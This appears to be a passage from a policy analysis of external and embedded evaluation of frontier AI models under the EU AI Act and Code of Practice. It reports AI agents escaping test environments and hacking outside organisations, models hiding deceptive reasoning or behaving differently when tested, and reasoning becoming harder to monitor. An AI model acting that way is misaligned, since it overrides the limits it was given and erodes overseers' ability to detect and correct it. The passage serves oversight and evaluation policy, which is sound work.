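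None of the companies reported giving evaluators access to activations or gradients. Google's testers also had limits on how many requests they could send, although these were higher than for ordinary customers. Such limits can matter as much as the number of weeks allowed for testing. An evaluator who needs 100,000 attempts to measure a rare behaviour but may make only 2,000 a day needs 50 days for the attempts alone.

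#### Coverage of the four risks

OpenAI had the broadest programme. SecureBio tested GPT-5 for biological risks, Pattern Labs for hacking skills, METR for sabotage and self-replication, and Apollo Research for deception. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom tested the model's capabilities and safeguards in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

This programme may still have had a gap, because none of the nine organisations clearly tested for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that signatories must assess. Microsoft's red team came closest, since its work included psychosocial harms. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its testers, though external, had a stake in the product.

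For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute listed outside testing only for misalignment, such as deception and attempts at self-preservation. The rule applies to each risk separately, and the institute listed no outside tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Anthropic may still have complied, either by using evaluators it did not name publicly or by qualifying for an exception.

#### Who wrote up the results

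Google paid its external testers for their time and let them choose their own methods. Google's own experts then reviewed the material, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports. This arrangement keeps the testers' ability to find problems but loses much of their independent judgement about how serious those problems are.

OpenAI let evaluators fact-check its summary of their findings but had the final say over what appeared in the system card, the public document that describes a model's safety tests. METR was able to publish its full report for the same launch, so the evaluators did not all have the same bargaining power.

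The companies also differed in when they finished the tests. OpenAI finished after most of its staff could use GPT-5, while xAI and Z.ai finished before that stage. Either practice can satisfy the Code, which bases its deadline on the date a model goes on the market. But a test that ends just before launch cannot prevent any harm the model might cause earlier, while it is still inside the company.

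### What companies promised in writing

A company can invite outsiders to test one model but not the next, so its standing commitments matter too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies.

The SaferAI researchers scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave 0% if a framework did not mention a practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it was exemplary. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored each section and two others reviewed all the scores.

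Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median for the 12 companies was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any of them had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The scores on outside involvement varied widely:

| Commitment | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders vet or help design evaluation methods | 25% or less | No company scored more |
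| Outsiders repeat the company's capability evaluations | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI, 25% |
| Outsiders check that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42, 25% | Anthropic, 10% |
| Outsiders audit or review the company's practices | G42, 90% | Anthropic, 75%; OpenAI, 50%; Cohere, 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, 10% |
| The company lets outsiders report independently, without suppression | 0% | All 12 companies scored 0% |

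The last row is the most worrying for evaluators because no company had promised in its framework that outsiders could write their reports freely. Some companies allowed it in practice, as METR's GPT-5 report shows, but evaluators cannot rely on this because the companies are free to stop.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written rather than what they did, and describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark. The scores therefore do not measure compliance with the Code. A company could score well by promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor, while a company with good private arrangements but a vague public policy would score badly.

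G42's top score for external audits also calls for caution because SaferAI had helped the Abu Dhabi AI company write its framework, as the researchers disclosed. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the separate compliance framework it published that December, so its score may not reflect what it has since promised regulators. They had no framework to score for Mistral AI, which had not published the one it promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

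### Two releases in 2026

Two major releases in 2026 raised questions about the limits of outside testing. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access to it. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models and has some of the most experienced evaluators in the field.

That decision did not in itself break the Code, because Anthropic could have met the requirement with other qualified organisations. But the case illustrates a weakness in the rule, which lets a company replace an evaluator that has years of experience and deep technical knowledge with one that barely qualifies, as long as the company explains its choice to the AI Office.

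When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because the model might have been able to do the task. Martino Lena argues that this was a defensible choice about which error to prefer, but that the system card did not indicate that it was more than a technical matter.

The way evaluators count refusals can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model solves 60 of 200 dangerous tasks, fails 90 and refuses 50. It scores 55% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. An outside evaluator could narrow this range by running the 50 refused tasks on a version of the model trained not to refuse. If that version solved 20 of them, the best estimate would be 40%.

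How a company counts refusals could also affect whether it needs an outside evaluator. If the model's predecessor never refused and scored 32%, the new model would look less capable when refusals count as failures, and might qualify as similarly safe. Under OpenAI's method, it would look far more capable and would not qualify. The AI Office should therefore ask how a company counted refusals before accepting that its model is similarly safe.

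OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The change also affects external evaluators, because a model's written reasoning is one of their best ways to notice that it is deliberately doing badly on a test when they lack access to its internals.

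#### Whether companies have used the exceptions

A company that relies on an exception answers to the AI Office and does not have to tell the public. The Future of Life Institute described both exceptions and recorded no company as relying on either, but it could have known only if a company had chosen to disclose this. If a system card names no outside evaluator for a risk, a reader cannot tell whether the company used an exception, left out the evaluator's name or ignored the rule.

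The AI Office could fix this without revealing secrets by publishing how many Model Reports relied on each exception and for which risks, with company names left out. If many searches for manipulation experts had failed, for example, universities and funders would then know to train more of them.

### What the AI Office can now do

Until August 2026, the Commission could examine companies' models only if the companies agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that a Commission spokesperson welcomed OpenAI's transparency when the company offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

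Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use four powers against providers of general-purpose models, whether or not they have signed the Code:

- **Article 91:** demand documents and other information;
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model, either with its own staff or through independent experts that it appoints;
- **Article 93:** request corrective measures, including restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market;
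- **Article 101:** impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. A large company is unlikely to skip an outside study because of the fee, which may be less than €1 million. Delaying the launch for the study could cost far more, and the threat of a fine has to outweigh that cost too.

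If a signatory's Model Report included no outside test for biological risk, the AI Office could first ask for the company's correspondence with evaluators. If the correspondence left doubt about whether the company had met its duties, the Commission could appoint biosecurity experts to test the model, and press the company to add safeguards if they found a serious risk. The Commission could also fine the company once it had established a breach of the Act, even if the model turned out to be safe.

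### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers a document headed "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave external evaluators and what they did with safety recommendations from outside. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission's requests to developers also covered protection against theft and monitoring models after release.

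The Code leaves companies to judge what access is "appropriate", so the AI Office needs to compare their judgements before it can tell which are unreasonable. For example, if four companies let biosecurity evaluators fine-tune their models and a fifth allows only a chat interface, the fifth will have to explain what makes its model different.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Headlines such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the summer's security incidents to requests sent to dozens of companies, which could give the impression that all of them had to answer safety questions.

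A company that ignores a request for information can expect a second request, and then a fine for not replying. Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing to provide information is itself punishable, so the Commission would not first have to prove that the model was unsafe.

#### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report, said that the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office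 had found them insufficient. It quoted Virkkunen as saying that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had described for Astra.

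In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to go further and use evaluations, market withdrawals and fines where necessary. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results.

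#### Models that are not yet on the market

It is unclear how far the Act covers what a model does during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, calls this a structural gap because the models that escaped were still in internal testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend.

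A company that plans to release a model must bring in outside evaluators before the launch, but one that keeps a powerful model for its own staff may never reach that deadline. Companies can argue that the Act does not cover such a model. The Commission can reply that Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from developing a model with systemic risk, though that argument is stronger if the company later sells the model.

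### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission uses evaluations under Article 92 to investigate, and they are separate from the evaluations a signatory must arrange under the Code. A company cannot count on a Commission evaluation to replace a test it should have commissioned before release.

| | Evaluator hired by the provider | Evaluation by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis** | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | Article 92 of the AI Act |
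| **Which companies** | Signatories | All providers of general-purpose models |
| **Who chooses the evaluator** | The provider | The Commission |
| **When** | Before release, unless an exception applies | When the Commission needs to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk |
| **Who decides on access** | The provider, which must make it adequate | The Commission, within its legal powers |
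| **Possible result** | The provider takes the findings into account | The Commission requests changes or starts proceedings that may end in a fine |

An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission obtains access, selects experts and runs proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The March 2026 draft gave the Commission much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. Uuk (2026) wrote in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that it covered model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. Under the draft, the Commission could also make a provider switch off any logging that would let the provider follow the tests.

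The draft was weaker on the independence of the Commission's experts. It covered their ties to providers over the previous 12 months, while the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The Commission only had to take these ties into account, and experts did not have to declare their interests. Uuk wanted public declarations and a one-year ban on joining a provider after an evaluation. But he also proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because few others have the necessary skills.

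#### Whether the Commission has enough staff

The Commission will have to choose its cases carefully. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

Testing every model for all four specified risks would take 40 to 120 evaluations a year, based on the earlier estimate of 10 to 30 per risk. Even if all 36 people in the unit worked in nine teams of four, and each team completed six evaluations a year, they would finish 54. That would leave them no time to read Model Reports, and few of them are likely to be virologists. The Commission can appoint experts to add capacity, but it has to recruit them from the same small field as the companies do.

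For most models, the only outside test before release will be the one the provider commissions. The Commission can improve these tests by occasionally repeating one. A provider that knows the Commission might retest its model with full access to the weights has more reason to give its outside evaluators enough time.

### How Illinois differs

The US state of Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 under its law SB 315, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit will check a developer's compliance rather than test its models. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic's policy of May 2025 likewise promised roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer that operates in both Illinois and the EU will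 therefore need both kinds of check.

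## Evaluators working inside the companies

Embedded evaluation combines parts of an outside test, which examines a model, and an audit, which examines a company's procedures. The European Commission defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. Though they remain outsiders, the evaluators may have a desk in the provider's offices and a company laptop.

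### What evaluators can see from inside

An external evaluator usually gets a nearly finished model through an online interface and a few weeks to test it. An evaluator embedded in the company can also examine models that the company never intends to sell, versions saved during training, logs of what AI agents did for the company's own staff, and records of past incidents. If something looks odd, the evaluator can ask the engineer who built it.

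Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model miss some of the most severe risks. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how the company supervises the model, which an evaluator cannot learn from the model's answers. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

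Apollo Research adds that such tests could not have caught the escape of OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, but an embedded evaluator might have missed it too.

A model's behaviour during training can change the meaning of its final test results. Suppose a model writes down plans to deceive its testers in 1% of transcripts early in training, 8% halfway through and 0.5% at the end. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would find little to worry about, but one who knew about the 8% would ask whether the model had stopped planning to deceive or only stopped writing the plans down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this possibility and cites a related finding that, during one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that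 it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

In comments on the Code's second draft, Brundage suggested that assessors could become "employees for a week" every few months and then report to the EU on whether the company was complying. Brundage meant this partly to replace paperwork, reasoning that an assessor who visited many companies would write such reports more efficiently than an engineer who did it occasionally, and that a small firm might prefer hosting a visitor to writing a long document. The 2026 proposals involve much longer stays and would add to companies' existing duties.

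### The pledges of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The resignation followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported two reasons for the change of view: models were increasingly able to build their successors, and safety incidents were accumulating, including at Anthropic.

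Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by common safety standards among companies in democracies and agreements with authoritarian states. Outsiders would have to verify that companies were following any limits they had agreed to. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to Nolan, the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, and publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

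Other leaders responded within days, with differing degrees of commitment:

- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).
- **Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft** signalled general support, which Charnock and colleagues distinguish from the commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI.
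- **Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind** wrote one of the five posts that the AI Evaluator Forum cited as calls for embedding outside organisations. In July, Hassabis had proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

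#### Whether the companies changed their position

There is only weak evidence that the pledges reverse the companies' earlier positions. In February 2025, several providers called grey-box and white-box access "a red line", and employee-like access can go further than that. But those providers were anonymous, and Amodei reportedly favoured mandatory outside assessment even then.

The earlier papers also opposed making outside assessment mandatory. Microsoft had asked the drafters to make it optional, and Nadella can support embedded evaluators now without contradicting that request. A company has much more freedom to choose its evaluators, negotiate the terms and end the arrangement when it volunteers than when a regulator can fine it for refusing.

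Amodei (2026) goes further than a voluntary pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, which proposes principles for AI legislation. One of them is embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proposal is evidence of Anthropic's position but doesn't show that the rest of the industry agrees.

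The pledges weaken the old argument that deep access is always too dangerous, since two leading companies have promised it to outsiders. The pledges do not affect arguments about cost, choice of evaluator or legal compulsion.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason not to let the companies write the terms for embedded evaluators, though it does not make embedding them a bad idea.

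### Five conditions for credible evaluators

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on those terms. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. So did Markus Anderljung, who had helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. Several other signatories run evaluation organisations that could win this kind of work. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

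1. **Independence.** The AI company must not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
2. **Several points of view.** Each company should host more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
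3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and speak directly to the board. The company may redact material only through a time-limited process and to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits, and also funding, which should continue after an unflattering report.
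5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff one-to-one. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

The fourth condition goes beyond the Code's ban on retaliation by also protecting an evaluator's funding, but the letter does not say who would provide the money.

The third condition lets companies withhold some information, because much of what an embedded evaluator sees is intellectual property. For example, if a training method caused a model to deceive people, the company could call the method a trade secret and remove the explanation from the report.

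The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside access. If it replaced that access, the few organisations embedded in a company would be the only external evaluators with findings to report.

### How an embedded assessment could work

Three days after the letter, the research organisation GovAI published the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which has the most detailed design. Its eight authors include Anderljung and another of the Code's drafters, Anka Reuel. Jacob Charnock had also led the earlier work on levels of model access.

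The paper focuses on the risks of AI that companies use internally, for example to write code or train other models. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions and permissions those agents have, and whether models remain aligned with their developers' intentions throughout training and use. The authors want to extend the assessments later to other areas, such as the protection of model weights.

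Evaluators would get the same level of access to infrastructure, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. A company could refuse a request only if it gave a specific reason. Usually, the evaluator instead has to justify each request, without knowing what the company has.

For most other features, the paper lists several options and recommends one of the more demanding:

| | Least demanding option | What the authors recommend |
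|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A fixed period | Continuous assessment, with periodic reviews of flexible length until that is feasible |
| **Timing** | Whenever the company chooses | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| **Publication** | No public sign that a review took place | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| **Escalation** | No formal procedure | A senior employee who must answer for the response, then the board or another oversight body |

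The company could redact sensitive details, but the evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. As the practice matures, evaluators would report very serious unresolved problems to a government body.

#### Security on the premises

One argument for having evaluators work on site is that it can make deep access safer. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and a hacker might steal them. On site, the evaluator can use a company device in a locked room, and staff can check whatever leaves it. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work in secured rooms at the banks they inspect, with read-only access to the relevant systems.

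Embedding evaluators in the companies partly addresses the industry's concern about stolen weights, but it makes the trade-secret problem worse because evaluators may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work. The paper suggests separating them from unrelated teams and making them wait before joining a competitor. With a long enough wait, an evaluator could pose less of a risk than an ordinary employee who is free to change companies.

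To reassure companies that fear embarrassment or lawsuits, the paper suggests exit clauses that "could even allow developers to withdraw" before publication. These clauses would undermine the paper's other suggestions, because a company would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were bad. If contracts include such a clause, evaluators should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew.

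#### Testing a company's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is narrower, covering only the risk that a model secretly works against its developers. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. For example, a company might claim that its training never rewards a model for misleading its overseers. Evaluators would look for training tasks in which misleading an overseer earned a higher score, and a single clear case would disprove the claim.

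This method produces clearer results than a general review of how well a company manages risk. But a company can protect itself by claiming little, so evaluators also need to be able to point out claims that a careful developer should have made but did not.

Apollo Research has separately called for third parties to assess training runs as a standard part of frontier AI safety. The assessors would study saved versions of the model, its training tasks and reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

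### The first assessments

Outside evaluators have only recently begun working inside AI companies. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, working on site for six days.

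The second case shows why working inside the company is not enough. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But they could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when they found gaps.

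On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a separate White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

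The terms for one of the four support this criticism. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will have roughly 500 working days in total, far more than most outside evaluators have had, but its access is temporary and may not match an employee's. It will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

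Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to find out if OpenAI refuses it access to something important.

### What European governments are considering

On 16 September, four days after Amodei's first essay, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how to support their efforts "to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The following week, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither statement committed the EU to placing evaluators inside companies, which mandatory testing does not require.

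The AI Office invited experts on 27 November to an online workshop on embedded evaluation, to be held in January 2027. Applicants submit proposals for how to conduct such evaluations, and the Office will combine these into a document for discussion. It cited the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, the GovAI paper and Apollo Research's principles as examples.

The European Commission's questions cover most of the points on which a company and an evaluator might disagree:

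- **Qualifications.** What should embedded evaluators need beyond the criteria for other external evaluators, and should there be public tiers of qualification?
- **Access.** Should they see internal-only models, training data, logs, monitoring systems and incident records? Should companies warn them about new training methods? Who settles a dispute when they want to widen an assessment?
- **Publication.** What may evaluators publish about the terms, the findings and any access they were refused? On what grounds may a company redact or delay a report, and for how long?

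The Office also asks which risks embedded evaluation suits best. It probably suits loss of control better than biological weapons, because evaluators can find an agent evading instructions in a company's logs but cannot tell from them how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

Hungary wants public officials to have a more direct role. An informal discussion paper it published in October proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team could join companies' work during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Bede (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán* that the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the plan at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. Tanács said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

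Such a team could halt a training run, a power that none of the evaluators' proposals includes. METR and Apollo Research can publish a warning but cannot stop the training. The Commission can already request restrictions on a model or its withdrawal from the market, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers models still in development. Hungary's plan would therefore probably need new legislation, as well as experts willing to leave a small and well-paid field for public service.

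### Whether the Code already requires embedded access

Appendix 3.5 does not mention offices, staff interviews or a permanent presence, and a company can usually give evaluators the access and information they need for a model evaluation remotely.

Parts of embedded evaluation could still be compulsory in some cases, especially for loss of control. If evaluators can detect a tendency to deceive only by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training, a company that provides only the final version may not have given them adequate access. Appendix 3.4 already lists relevant training data and past test results among the information that evaluators should receive, as appropriate.

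The AI Office could strengthen this argument through its workshop, where participants will discuss the "state of the art" in embedded evaluation. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods. If the Office concluded that embedded evaluation was the state of the art for loss of control, a company would find it harder to justify relying on a three-week remote test. That conclusion would be premature now because there are only a few examples of embedded evaluation.

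The argument covers only some of what an embedded evaluator might examine. Reviewing incident records or the supervision of internal agents is closer to auditing the company than to evaluating a model, so it fits better under the Code's separate provision for outside assurance of risk management, which also applies only "as appropriate". Appendix 3.5 is an even weaker basis for access to a model that the company never plans to release.

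A company can use embedded evaluators to meet its duty under Appendix 3.5, but one team may cover only some of the risks. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, for example, would cover only loss of control.

### Capture, secrecy and cost

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to share the staff's assumptions, or find it awkward to criticise people they have lunch with. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This is sensible, but it does not address friendships with staff or the hope of a job at the company.

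Rotating evaluators would help, and the AI Office lists rotation and cooling-off periods among its topics. Some senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, have a one-year cooling-off period before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised. But much of an embedded evaluator's value comes from knowing the company's systems well, and rotation loses some of that knowledge. Hosting several organisations at once, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, avoids this problem because long-standing evaluators can stay while newcomers question what the others have stopped noticing.

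Secrecy could also make embedded evaluators less useful to the public than their access suggests. They see more than other outsiders, but a larger share of what they see is confidential. A report with important passages removed may reassure readers who assume that an evaluator with full access would have warned the public of any serious problem. Quarterly reports that list refused requests and material redactions would make that mistake less likely.

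Companies also worry that a court can order them to disclose what an outside reviewer found, as happened when Capital One had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, as long as embedding is voluntary, a company that admits evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids. That disadvantage is one of the better arguments for a common requirement.

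The largest companies can probably afford the financial cost. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an evaluator who prevented one such incident could save far more than a team costs. The shortage of people is harder to solve. If five companies each hosted two permanent teams of six, they would need 60 specialists. The same people could carry out 90 pre-release evaluations a year if they worked in teams of four that each completed six studies.

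Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from pre-release testing to work inside the companies, at least until the field grows. Tests for loss of control would be most affected, because both kinds of work need the same experts. A company searching for an outside evaluator before a launch could then be more likely to find none available, and so qualify for the Code's exception.
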